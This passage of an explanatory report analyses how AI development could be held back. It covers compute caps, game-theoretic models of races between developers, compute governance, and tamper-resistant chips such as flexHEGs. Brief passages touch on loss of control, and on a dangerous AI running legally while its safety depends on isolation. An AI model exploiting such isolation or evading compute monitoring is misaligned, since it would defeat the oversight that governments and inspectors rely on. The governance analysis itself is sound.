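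*Keep the Future Human* gives an example in its appendixes of how this could start. The US government asks companies to pause any training above the cap for national security reasons, and within about a year it requires them to register large training runs. It then negotiates with China and the other countries that make advanced chips to set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members deny advanced chips to countries that don't join.

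In the same example, the United States would tell other countries from the beginning that it may lift its pause if they do not take similar steps. This is a sensible negotiating position, but a refusal could restart the race. Aguirre also noted that great powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they strongly want. They have sometimes chosen not to develop one, as with armies of cloned soldiers. His plan therefore requires the United States and China to each decide for themselves against superintelligence before signing anything. He thought this change of mind would most likely take an intense campaign or a serious AI disaster.

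Under this plan, a developer who can show that a system is provably safe escapes strict liability, and the international agency could raise the cap once AI reached "the level of provable safety guarantees". In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre wrote that mathematical proof may be one of the few materials strong enough to reinforce the gates against AGI. He was willing to wait for AGI until someone could build it in a guaranteed safe way.

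The caps might not last that long. Aguirre expected them to become harder to maintain over the next decade, and cited a study of image recognition which found that reaching a given level of performance took 2.5 times less computing each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, the agency would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold in five years, and nearly a millionfold in fifteen, to keep capability where it was. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would then fall to about 10²¹, which a single H100, a common AI chip at the time, could perform in about twelve days by Aguirre's rough figures. The trend may not carry over, and chips will change, but compute caps look much more realistic as a restraint for five years than for the fifteen that ARIA had in mind.

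### Assuming, easing and enforcing restraint

The idea that certificates hold unverified systems back, which readers can easily take from these roadmaps, conflates three claims that need different evidence.

Some of the restraint is an *outside assumption*, meaning that the technical work needs it but does nothing to bring it about. Examples are the year-long halt in Kolly and Segerie's account, the US pause at the start of Aguirre's example, and the mandate behind Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware. Whether these are realistic depends on politics, so a better proof about a power grid is not evidence either way.

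Elsewhere in the roadmaps, certificates make restraint easier. They can make waiting less expensive, because certified systems earn money in the meantime, or help parties check what others have deployed. They can also give a regulator a clear condition for lifting a ban. ARIA's 2024 thesis relies mainly on this claim, which would be wrong if certified systems were worth little or if governments raced even after seeing good certificates.

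Finally, verified technology might *enforce* restraint, either through a chip that cannot run unproven code or through the defensive AI that Dalrymple described in 2022. This is the only one of the three approaches that works on a developer who has not agreed to anything, but it would fail if the hardware had a flaw or the AI were too weak.

Enforcement would make the plan less dependent on governance, but in every roadmap that includes it, someone has to cooperate first. Governments have to require the chips, laboratories have to wait while the coalition builds its AI, and operators have to install Bengio and colleagues' guardrail.

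| Roadmap | Who restrains, and how | For how long | If restraint fails | Kind of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davidad (2022), with Kolly and Segerie (2023) | Laboratories pause by agreement, then a verified AI takes over | A pause of at least a year, then perhaps some decades under the AI | The plan could fail rapidly | Assumed, then enforced |
| Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) | Governments require hardware that runs only proven code | No end date | Devices under attack erase their keys | Enforced, after an assumed mandate |
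| Dalrymple (2024) | Governments and developers agree voluntarily and check each other's certificates | Under 15 years | No stated fallback | Eased |
| *The Hopium Wars* (2024) | National regulators hold back AGI; the US and China press other countries | Until AGI has quantitative guarantees, perhaps two decades | Every side loses | Assumed, partly eased |
| Bengio and colleagues (2025) | Governments, through law and treaties | No fixed period | Guardrails on agents, and perhaps a safe superintelligent defender | Assumed, partly eased |
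| Keep the Future Human (2025) | Governments, through compute caps, liability, licences and a treaty, with chip controls as support | Until provable guarantees exist | The US may lift its pause | Assumed, partly eased |

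## Would rival developers choose to hold back?

Dalrymple tried to answer this with a small two-player game in an appendix to ARIA's 2024 thesis. The players could be companies or countries. Each chooses either *safe design*, which means using powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, or *mainstream* development, which has no such limit. One player then wins the race, and the winner's AI either works as intended or causes an accident that ruins both players.

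### The game in ARIA's thesis

An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning with a mainstream AI that works is worth 1. The other payoffs depend on the following quantities, shown with the values that Dalrymple chose:

- **pS** and **pM** are the chances of an accident if the winner used safe design (0.6 per cent) or mainstream development (50 per cent).
- **T** is the number of years for which safe players restrict themselves, until certified systems can end the acute risk period.
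- **α₀** is the share of mainstream AI's economic value that safe design provides during those years.
- **γ** is the discount factor, or how much a pound next year is worth today. Dalrymple used 1/1.0533, from the American central bank's interest rate of 5.33 per cent.
- **β** is the share of the winner's value that the loser keeps if the winner's AI is mainstream and works (10 per cent).

A safe player earns the fraction α₀ for T years and the full amount afterwards. Over the whole future, the player therefore keeps a share

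α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ)

of what mainstream AI would be worth. The term γᵀ is the part of the total, in today's money, that arrives after year T. For the situation Dalrymple expected after a successful programme, T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9 per cent. Then γᵀ is 59.5 per cent and α is 66 per cent.

Dalrymple also assumed that a safe player beats a mainstream one only 5 per cent of the time, and that two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. The loser of a safe race keeps at least 99 per cent of the winner's value, because he expected safe designs to serve many countries. These assumptions give one player the following payoffs:

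| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a player who races alone wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. The few races that the safe rival wins add another 0.03.

A player does better by making the same choice as its rival. If the rival holds back, the player's payoff is 0.66 for holding back and 0.51 for racing; if the rival races, it is 0.08 for holding back and 0.28 for racing. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares catches nothing.

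### When restraint is stable

The result is easier to understand if a lone racer always wins and both players get the same value from a safe race. When the rival holds back, holding back is worth α(1 − pS) and racing is worth 1 − pM. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

α(1 − pS) > 1 − pM.

This condition still holds if the safe player sometimes wins. The racer then sometimes receives the payoff from safe design, which brings the value of racing closer to the value of restraint but never past it.

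If the rival races, a player who holds back gets only the loser's share, and only if the mainstream AI works, so holding back is worth β(1 − pM). Racing gives an even chance of winning, so it is worth (1 − pM)(1 + β)/2. The factor 1 − pM cancels when the two are compared, so racing is worth more if β < 1. Mutual racing is therefore stable whenever losing is worse than winning, however dangerous the AI is.

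*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result through a similar cancellation. In its model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of both players' calculations, and each races for fear that the other will get there first. In ARIA's game, the catastrophe cancels out only for a player who already expects the rival to race. Even then the cancellation is not quite exact, because Dalrymple gives the safe player a 5 per cent chance of winning, and mutual racing stops being stable if pM is above about 93 per cent.

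The game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma* when restraint is worth less than racing alone but still more than racing together:

(1 − pM)(1 + β)/2 < α(1 − pS) < 1 − pM.

Both players would then gain by holding back together, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. If α(1 − pS) is below the lower limit, the game is a *deadlock*, in which both players would rather race each other than both hold back.

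Dalrymple placed people's 2024 beliefs in the deadlock region because they expected the guaranteed-safe route to take about 30 years and to provide 3 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. He hoped a successful programme would change these estimates to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would make the game a stag hunt. A demonstration on a power grid could therefore matter even to countries that never use the controller, if it persuades them that the route is short enough.

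At the thesis's limits of T = 15 years and α₀ = 5 per cent, restraint is worth 0.48 and racing alone about 0.50, so the game is narrowly a prisoner's dilemma. With α₀ still at 5 per cent, T would have to be about 14 years or less for restraint to be worth at least as much as racing alone.

### How dangerous racing has to look

These results depend heavily on the 50 per cent chance of an accident, which is not an estimate from evidence. Dalrymple described it as "minimally confident", meaning the figure for someone who does not know whether an accident will happen. The next table gives results for lower values of pM if safe design never causes an accident and α₀ remains at 16.9 per cent. These figures and the further calculations below follow from the model but are not ARIA's results.

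| Chance of a mainstream accident, pM | Restraint is stable for T up to | Prisoner's dilemma for T up to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 17.7 years | 39.7 years |
| 20 per cent | 5.3 years | 21.6 years |
| 10 per cent | 2.5 years | 18.0 years |

A fifteen-year wait would be stable only if both players thought mainstream AI had at least a 45 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers, in their own model. In ARIA's game, that figure would make restraint stable for only 3.8 years.

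The discount rate matters almost as much. In another version of the game, Dalrymple used 1 per cent a year, a rate meant for the distant future. At that rate, players who see a 10 per cent risk could hold back for about 13 years instead of 2.5. At 10 per cent a year, even players who see a 50 per cent risk would stop holding back after less than ten years. Governments that care about the next generation may use the low rate, but Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party also has to win elections, which makes short-term results more important. A company that has to satisfy its investors could be even more impatient.

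A better case for restraint is that a catastrophe may be much worse than Dalrymple's payoffs imply. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, players compare everything with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Let W be how much better it is to win than to be in that world, and D how much worse a catastrophe is. A lone racer then expects (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the chance of catastrophe, so restraint is stable if

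p > W/(W + D).

A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 per cent risk is enough if it would be 99 times as bad. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

This is the same condition as in ARIA's game. At α = 66 per cent, an accident leaves a player 0.66 worse off than mutual restraint would, and winning alone leaves it 0.34 better off. A catastrophe is then only about twice as bad as winning is good, and the threshold is 34 per cent. Dalrymple's players treat the catastrophe as lost economic returns, discounted at 5.33 per cent a year. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than a decade of reduced profits should use an α much closer to 1, and will find restraint worthwhile at a much lower risk.

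But the people in charge may not see it that way. A commenter on the essay pointed out that fast progress might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader with that in mind could believe extinction would be terrible and still feel that ten years is a long time to wait.

Other writers assume that leaders care mostly about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses security by this measure, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper leaves accidents out of the measure because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. In ARIA's terms, such leaders put pM near zero or discount the future steeply.

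Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that view in *Against racing to AGI*. They think advocates of racing overestimate what the winner gains and overlook that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. It rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both are true, they argue, a race could provoke a war between great powers or end in loss of control, so states should prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other.

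These disagreements are mostly about what leaders believe and want, which game theory cannot settle. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) of RAND likewise found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a series of games could create conditions for cooperation.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

In a stag hunt, an agreement needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies the hard part as "verification and assurance". ARIA's payoffs make it possible to calculate how sure a player has to be.

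Holding back is better than racing by 0.15 if the rival also holds back, and worse by 0.20 if the rival races. A player should therefore hold back only if the chance that the rival will do so is at least 0.20/0.35, or about 57 per cent; a player who put the chance at 50 per cent would race.

The confidence each player needs in the other rises quickly as the case for restraint weakens. If pM is 40 per cent instead of 50, restraint is still stable over ten years, but each player needs to be 82 per cent sure that the other will hold back. Under the beliefs that Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would create (13 years and 6 per cent), the figure is 87 per cent. So even if the programme turned the deadlock into a stag hunt, two governments that distrust each other could still race.

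Restraint is harder to sustain with more developers. Suppose one racer is enough to ruin restraint for everyone, and the payoffs otherwise stay the same. If ten developers decide independently, each would have to be about 94 per cent sure that any given rival will hold back to reach the same 57 per cent confidence that all of them will. Developers do not decide independently, and a few large ones might lead the rest to hold back, but a two-player game leaves out this difficulty.

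### Players who disagree or are behind

Dalrymple gave both players the same estimate of pM. If their estimates differ, the more optimistic player decides the outcome. Over a ten-year wait, restraint is worthwhile only for a player who puts pM above about 34 per cent. If one government believes it is 50 per cent and the other 20, the optimistic government will race whatever the other does. The cautious government should then race too, because once it expects a race, the danger no longer affects its choice. Convincing most of the world that mainstream AI is dangerous would therefore not prevent a race if one capable developer remained unconvinced.

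The players may also have unequal chances of winning. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states choose to race or pause, and a leading state has an advantage that depends on its computing power, research and wealth. Racing increases a state's chance of winning but carries the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and it can be larger than 1.

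Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds when two equally capable states get nothing from losing and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels plotted. A mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6, and pausing becomes each state's best choice, whatever its rival does, at about 8.9. Between these values, both mutual pausing and mutual racing are stable, as in a stag hunt. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's value, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9, so agreements to share the benefits of AI would make a pause easier.

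Now suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. That state should pause whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1.4. But the trailing state should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused, because the pause is its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values of C "subversion".

If the leading countries restrict themselves to certified systems, they give the countries behind them a reason to race. This outcome cannot arise in ARIA's symmetrical game, and it is a serious problem for a plan that starts with a few careful countries. The leaders could offer the countries behind them a share of the benefits, which reduces the prize for overtaking, or they could prevent those countries from racing.

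### Watching a rival over time

ARIA's players choose once, for good. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which could help or hurt.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at rate u with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate v with its rival's.

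Let h be a single figure for the danger of racing, averaged in a way that gives the firm the same expected profits as the changing danger would. There are three cases:

- If h is below (1 − g)(u − v), racing is stable and the firms cannot sustain a permanent agreement to advance only as fast as safety does.
- If h is between (1 − g)(u − v) and (1 − g)u, both racing and this slower pace are stable.
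- If h is above (1 − g)u, the slower pace is stable and all-out racing is not.

The middle case closely resembles the stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, u is 2, v is 1 and g is 0.5, so the middle region runs from 0.5 to 1, and h falls within it at 0.9. A leading firm that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the firm race.

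Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. At g = 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Progress on safety also makes racing less dangerous, but under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions it reduces the gains from racing by more than it reduces the danger. Guaranteed-safe AI could therefore make restraint easier if its methods improve the safety of the systems that companies are racing to build, though it is not obvious that a better certificate for a grid controller would do so.

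The firms in this model give up less than ARIA's players. They can keep improving their general AI as fast as safety research advances, whereas ARIA's players who choose safe design must do without uncertified AI for T years. Firms might therefore accept a slower pace but still refuse the guaranteed-safe route.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its internal models for a time L before releasing them, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of L(1 − g). In the middle region, provided the danger never becomes too high, the slower pace is stable only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies could shorten this delay.

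An older model appears to contradict them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, it found that a disaster becomes *more* likely when teams know too much about their rivals' progress. Teams are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly tied, and information can reveal that the race is close.

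The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose only once. They can use what they know to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but they cannot respond if a rival breaks an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so a firm that expects its rival to notice cheating quickly has less reason to cheat. An inspection scheme would therefore work best if it promptly reported whether each developer was keeping to the agreed pace. A one-off announcement that two developers are equally advanced could lead them to sacrifice more safety.

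The length of the wait will also change as people learn more. If a ten-year programme stays on schedule, restraint becomes easier to sustain. With five years left, players would hold back if they put the risk at 19 per cent or more, down from 34. But if they came to expect another twenty years, the threshold would rise to 54 per cent. Players who began with Dalrymple's estimate of 50 per cent would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, even though nobody had broken the agreement. The same could happen if mainstream developers made their AI safer, or merely persuaded people that they had.

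### When trust is not enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back, so restraint requires changing the payoffs.

With ARIA's ten-year wait, pM at 10 per cent and no accidents from safe design, restraint is worth 0.66 and racing alone is worth 0.90. If inspectors sometimes discover a secret project, shut it down and let its owner rejoin the safe group, the owner gets 0.66 when they find the project and 0.90 on average when they do not. The owner loses nothing by trying, so detection alone deters no one unless it is certain.

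With a penalty, the result is different. Suppose that a player whose project is discovered ends up with 0.10, as if it had lost a mainstream race. If d is the chance that inspectors find the project in time, restraint is stable when

0.66 > 0.90(1 − d) + 0.10d,

which requires d to be at least 30 per cent. For a fifteen-year wait, it would have to be about 44 per cent. These are not impossibly high figures, but the penalty is severe, and other countries would have to be able to impose it on a major power. They would also have to find the project before it succeeded, because a state with the most powerful AI in the world might be able to ignore them.

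## Can control of chips and data centres keep unverified systems in check?

Inspectors who want to find a secret AI project before it succeeds need something to look for. Most proposals have them look for computing power, or *compute*. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hide, whereas a data centre is a large building full of scarce machines. *Compute governance* means steering AI development by monitoring these machines or limiting access to them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons to think it can work:

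- Developers of leading models need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes their data centres **detectable**.
- A chip is a physical object, so its seller or owner can **exclude** people from using it.
- Regulators can **count** chips and the operations they perform.
- **Few companies** can make the most advanced chips, or the machines that print their circuits.

In 2001, Yudkowsky expected computers to become so cheap that a lone hacker could build a dangerous AI. This has not happened for the most capable models. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), and relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. But the finished model can run on a few chips, so controlling a model's training is much easier than controlling its use afterwards.

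### From reporting to limits

The mildest tool is reporting. Developers and cloud companies tell a regulator how much compute each training run used, and a registry records who owns each advanced chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms and found that existing reporting rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

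Cloud companies could do some of the checking now, because they already record chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing. Ansari cites software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters are cruder, since they cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation. Some researchers hope to do better with side channels, the physical signals that hardware gives off as it runs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers this approach.

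Licensing is a stronger control because developers need permission before they begin a large run. Cloud companies can enforce it by closing accounts, which they already do for other reasons. But a customer they turn away can try a provider in another country, and closing accounts doesn't stop a company that has its own data centre.

A training cap forbids anyone from doing training runs above a certain size. Barnett, who works at MIRI, says that under a serious cap, governments would move every cluster of AI chips above some size into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring. They would also restrict research that could make the cap obsolete. Existing models could keep running, which would make the cap easier to accept.

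Limits on *inference*, the running of a finished model, are harder to enforce. Keep the Future Human proposes a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. This might stop a huge system from thinking extremely fast, but it would not affect a dangerous model running on five chips. To stop such a model, monitors would have to find and watch even small clusters.

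### Guarantees built into the chip

All of these tools require somebody to check what the chips are doing, and states don't like to let rivals inside their data centres. A *hardware-enabled guarantee* moves the check into the chip or its casing. In the simpler versions that *Keep the Future Human* lists, a chip works only in an approved place, connects only to approved chips, or stops after a set amount of computing until its owner gets a new licence.

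The most ambitious version is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Dalrymple came up with the concept, and ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), is by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple and Ammann.

In this design, each AI chip sits in a sealed case with an extra chip called the *guarantee processor*. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record, encrypt and sign it. If sensors detect someone breaking into the case, the device wipes its secret keys. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip.

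Suppose a government has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips in its data centre pass intermediate results to one another during training, and guarantee processors attach a signed receipt to each result, recording the computing that went into it. The processors add up these receipts without counting any work twice and issue one signed statement that the model took less than 10²⁷ FLOP. A foreign inspector can check the signature without learning the model's design, its training data or the exact amount of computing.

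The government might still have secretly trained a second model. To rule this out, it has to produce receipts for everything its chips have done, and the receipts have to add up to the data centre's full capacity. Petrie and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. It would provide the evidence about secret training that safety certificates cannot. But the accounts include only chips with guarantee processors, so inspectors would also need a register of powerful chips and would have to monitor the factories that make them.

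Fast detection of cheating could affect whether states choose to hold back. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, used a simple game to estimate how fast it has to be. An agreement would be stable if a state that cheats has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning before the others react, if states put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10 per cent or more, and if they think victory is less than about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. These figures make sense if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, because cheating is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as keeping the agreement. In ARIA's game, a lone racer wins 95 per cent of the time. Using that figure instead of 75 per cent would raise the value of cheating to about 1.28.

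FlexHEGs could enforce rules as well as provide evidence. The guarantee processor would block any computation that broke the rules, and would stop the chip if its owner failed to install a regular update, which might be due every three months. The owner or a group of states could have the power to change the rules. However, a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave the agreement by making ordinary chips again.

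Dalrymple originally wanted a more ambitious design, in which the chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself and never need to report to an authority. Its software would have no bugs, and no one could tamper with the chip. The rules would also limit what later rules could require, so that no government could use the chips for surveillance.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, because a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. Many safety properties of frontier models are also too hard to define precisely for a chip to test them. Because nobody could reasonably trust a new device to be flawless, inspectors would have to visit the chips, which would require a list of where they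 are.

A flexHEG could probably limit the amount of computing long before it could ensure that a program was safe. Limiting computing is useful for restraining unverified systems, but some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI hope for much more from hardware.

### Chips that run only proven programs

The chip that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed would test safety directly, by checking a proof that comes with the program. They credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, with making a strong case for such proof-carrying code. Checking the proofs would be easy, but finding programs that pass would be much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect most of these programs to be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models are too messy for formal verification. They hoped that other AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a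 proof. Until this works for general AI, a strict version of their chip would stop nearly every general system in use, including those built by careful developers.

Chip controls might also stop the neural networks that are supposed to discover the algorithms and write the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted each specification to match the risk, so a network might be allowed to run with only a proof that it would stay inside an isolated computer. But then the most dangerous AI in the world might be running legally on the controlled chips, and its safety would depend on the isolation.

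Another problem is who may change the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed "provable meta-contracts", which are rules in secure hardware about how people may alter the other rules, for example by a vote. Dalrymple has a similar plan to limit future rules, which Petrie and colleagues consider very difficult because engineers would need a formal language that could define a term like "backdoor" exactly. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, so they would have to get it right the first time.

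### What exists in late 2026

In April 2026, Ansari classified flexHEGs and tamper-resistant compute meters as technically plausible mechanisms that have no working prototype.

Some of the hardware needed for this control already exists. The H100 chip has secret keys that its maker fuses into it, a secure mode that runs only signed firmware, and counters that track its operations. However, the counters were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Ansari also reports that the secure mode does not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, such as training frontier models. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into similar technology, the secure enclaves on Intel's processors.

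The extra circuitry for an off-switch need not take up much of a chip. One design scatters 10,000 security blocks across the chip, and each disables part of it unless it receives a valid licence. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, studied a way to slow a chip without switching it off. In a detailed simulation of an A100, an older data-centre chip, they restricted parts of the memory system while the chip ran language-model workloads. Making the shared cache eight times slower to respond slowed text generation by about 80 per cent but hardly affected prompt processing. Cutting the cache's capacity instead mainly slowed prompt processing. The controls needed fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit memory circuits and took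 effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond at ordinary speeds. Nobody has yet tested them in a physical chip, and the design does not specify how to detect a dangerous AI or who may slow it down.

Location tracking is much closer to use. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and maintain for several years.

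In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking measures in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said that representatives of Nvidia, which designs the H100, had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

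The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation in November. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee version would give officials up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and that periodic audits could count as one. Rehman worries that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming could move the evidence. Even a perfect tracker would show only where a chip is, and a chip in an approved data centre can still train an uncertified AI.

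Software alone is unlikely to be enough. A developer could in theory use cryptography to prove facts about a training run without revealing its details, but IFP, a think tank in Washington, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the companies began at the end of 2026, metering would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would continue to run with few guarantees or none in the meantime.

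Some quicker options offer less security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers changes to software and firmware, and retrofits to chips already in use. Governments could also send inspectors to data centres, which requires no new technology. Barnett suggests that if nobody trusted the monitoring, states could as a last resort switch off their AI chips and let rivals confirm it, though they would then lose the benefits of their existing AI.

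### How long a cap lasts

Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would not work forever, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes D FLOP today, and governments set the cap k times lower, at D/k. If the compute needed falls by a factor r every year, it will be D/rᵗ after t years. The cap stops working when this reaches D/k, which happens after

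t = ln k / ln r

years. A cap set 100 times below the dangerous level therefore lasts 4.2 years if r is 3, but only 2 years if r is 10.

Researchers disagree widely about r, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which that compute halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which makes r about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and Barnett gives 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. Its estimates of r have a median of 10 but range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

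| Estimate | r per year | How long a cap 100 times below the dangerous level lasts | Margin k needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 | 4.7 years | 20,000 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 6.6 to 2.6 years | 1,000 to 60 million |
| Barnett | 3 to 60 | 4.2 to 1.1 years | 59,000 to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 2 years | 10 billion |

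The lowest single figure, 2.7, is probably too low for this purpose because it covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, and ends in 2023. A value between 3 and 10 seems more realistic, so a hundredfold margin would last two to four years. Widespread on-chip metering is at least five and a half years away. Unless governments use cruder methods in the meantime, a cap set today would probably fail before the hardware to enforce it was in place.

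A bigger margin would help, but the cap soon becomes very restrictive. At r = 3, a cap has to be about 59,000 times below the dangerous level to last ten years. If that level were 10²⁹ FLOP, the cap would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴. Since the largest training runs have probably already exceeded 10²⁶, governments would have to forbid developers from training models like the ones people already use. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, either. Barnett points out that nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it, so governments might think they had a hundredfold margin when they had none.

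The formula also assumes steady progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the basis of modern language models. A cap might therefore last longer than expected and then fail within months of one discovery. The same research found much smaller gains for models trained with very little compute, perhaps 20-fold in ten years compared with 22,000-fold for large ones. This offers some reassurance about tiny training runs, though the models studied were far too weak to be dangerous.

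### Lowering the cap

Governments could keep their margin by dividing the cap by r every year. This would work until clusters big enough to exceed the cap were too small for inspectors to find.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP. About 116,000 H100s, each running at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could do this in 100 days, but a cluster that large would be very hard to hide. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, two of those chips could do the same job in the same time ten years later. Inspectors who can reliably find clusters of 1,000 chips or more could then enforce a falling cap for about 4.3 years, or about 8.5 years if they can find clusters of ten. If the compute required falls by a factor of 10 each year, these periods shrink to about 2 and 4 years. Faster chips would shorten them further.

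A falling cap is also harder to comply with and enforce. Every year, developers would lose permission to train models that had been legal the year before, and regulators would have to watch more owners, including smaller ones. Models trained before each reduction would also still exist.

Reducing r itself would be more effective. If restrictions on research cut r from 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold margin would last more than 11 years instead of about four. Barnett thinks some such restrictions are necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme without being noticed. But if AI can do the research instead, interviewing scientists and tracking where they work will reveal much less.

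### Models and chips that escape control

The formula covers the training of new models but not dangerous models that already exist. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines, and by late 2026 the best of these were only months behind the leading closed models. The weights of a top open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

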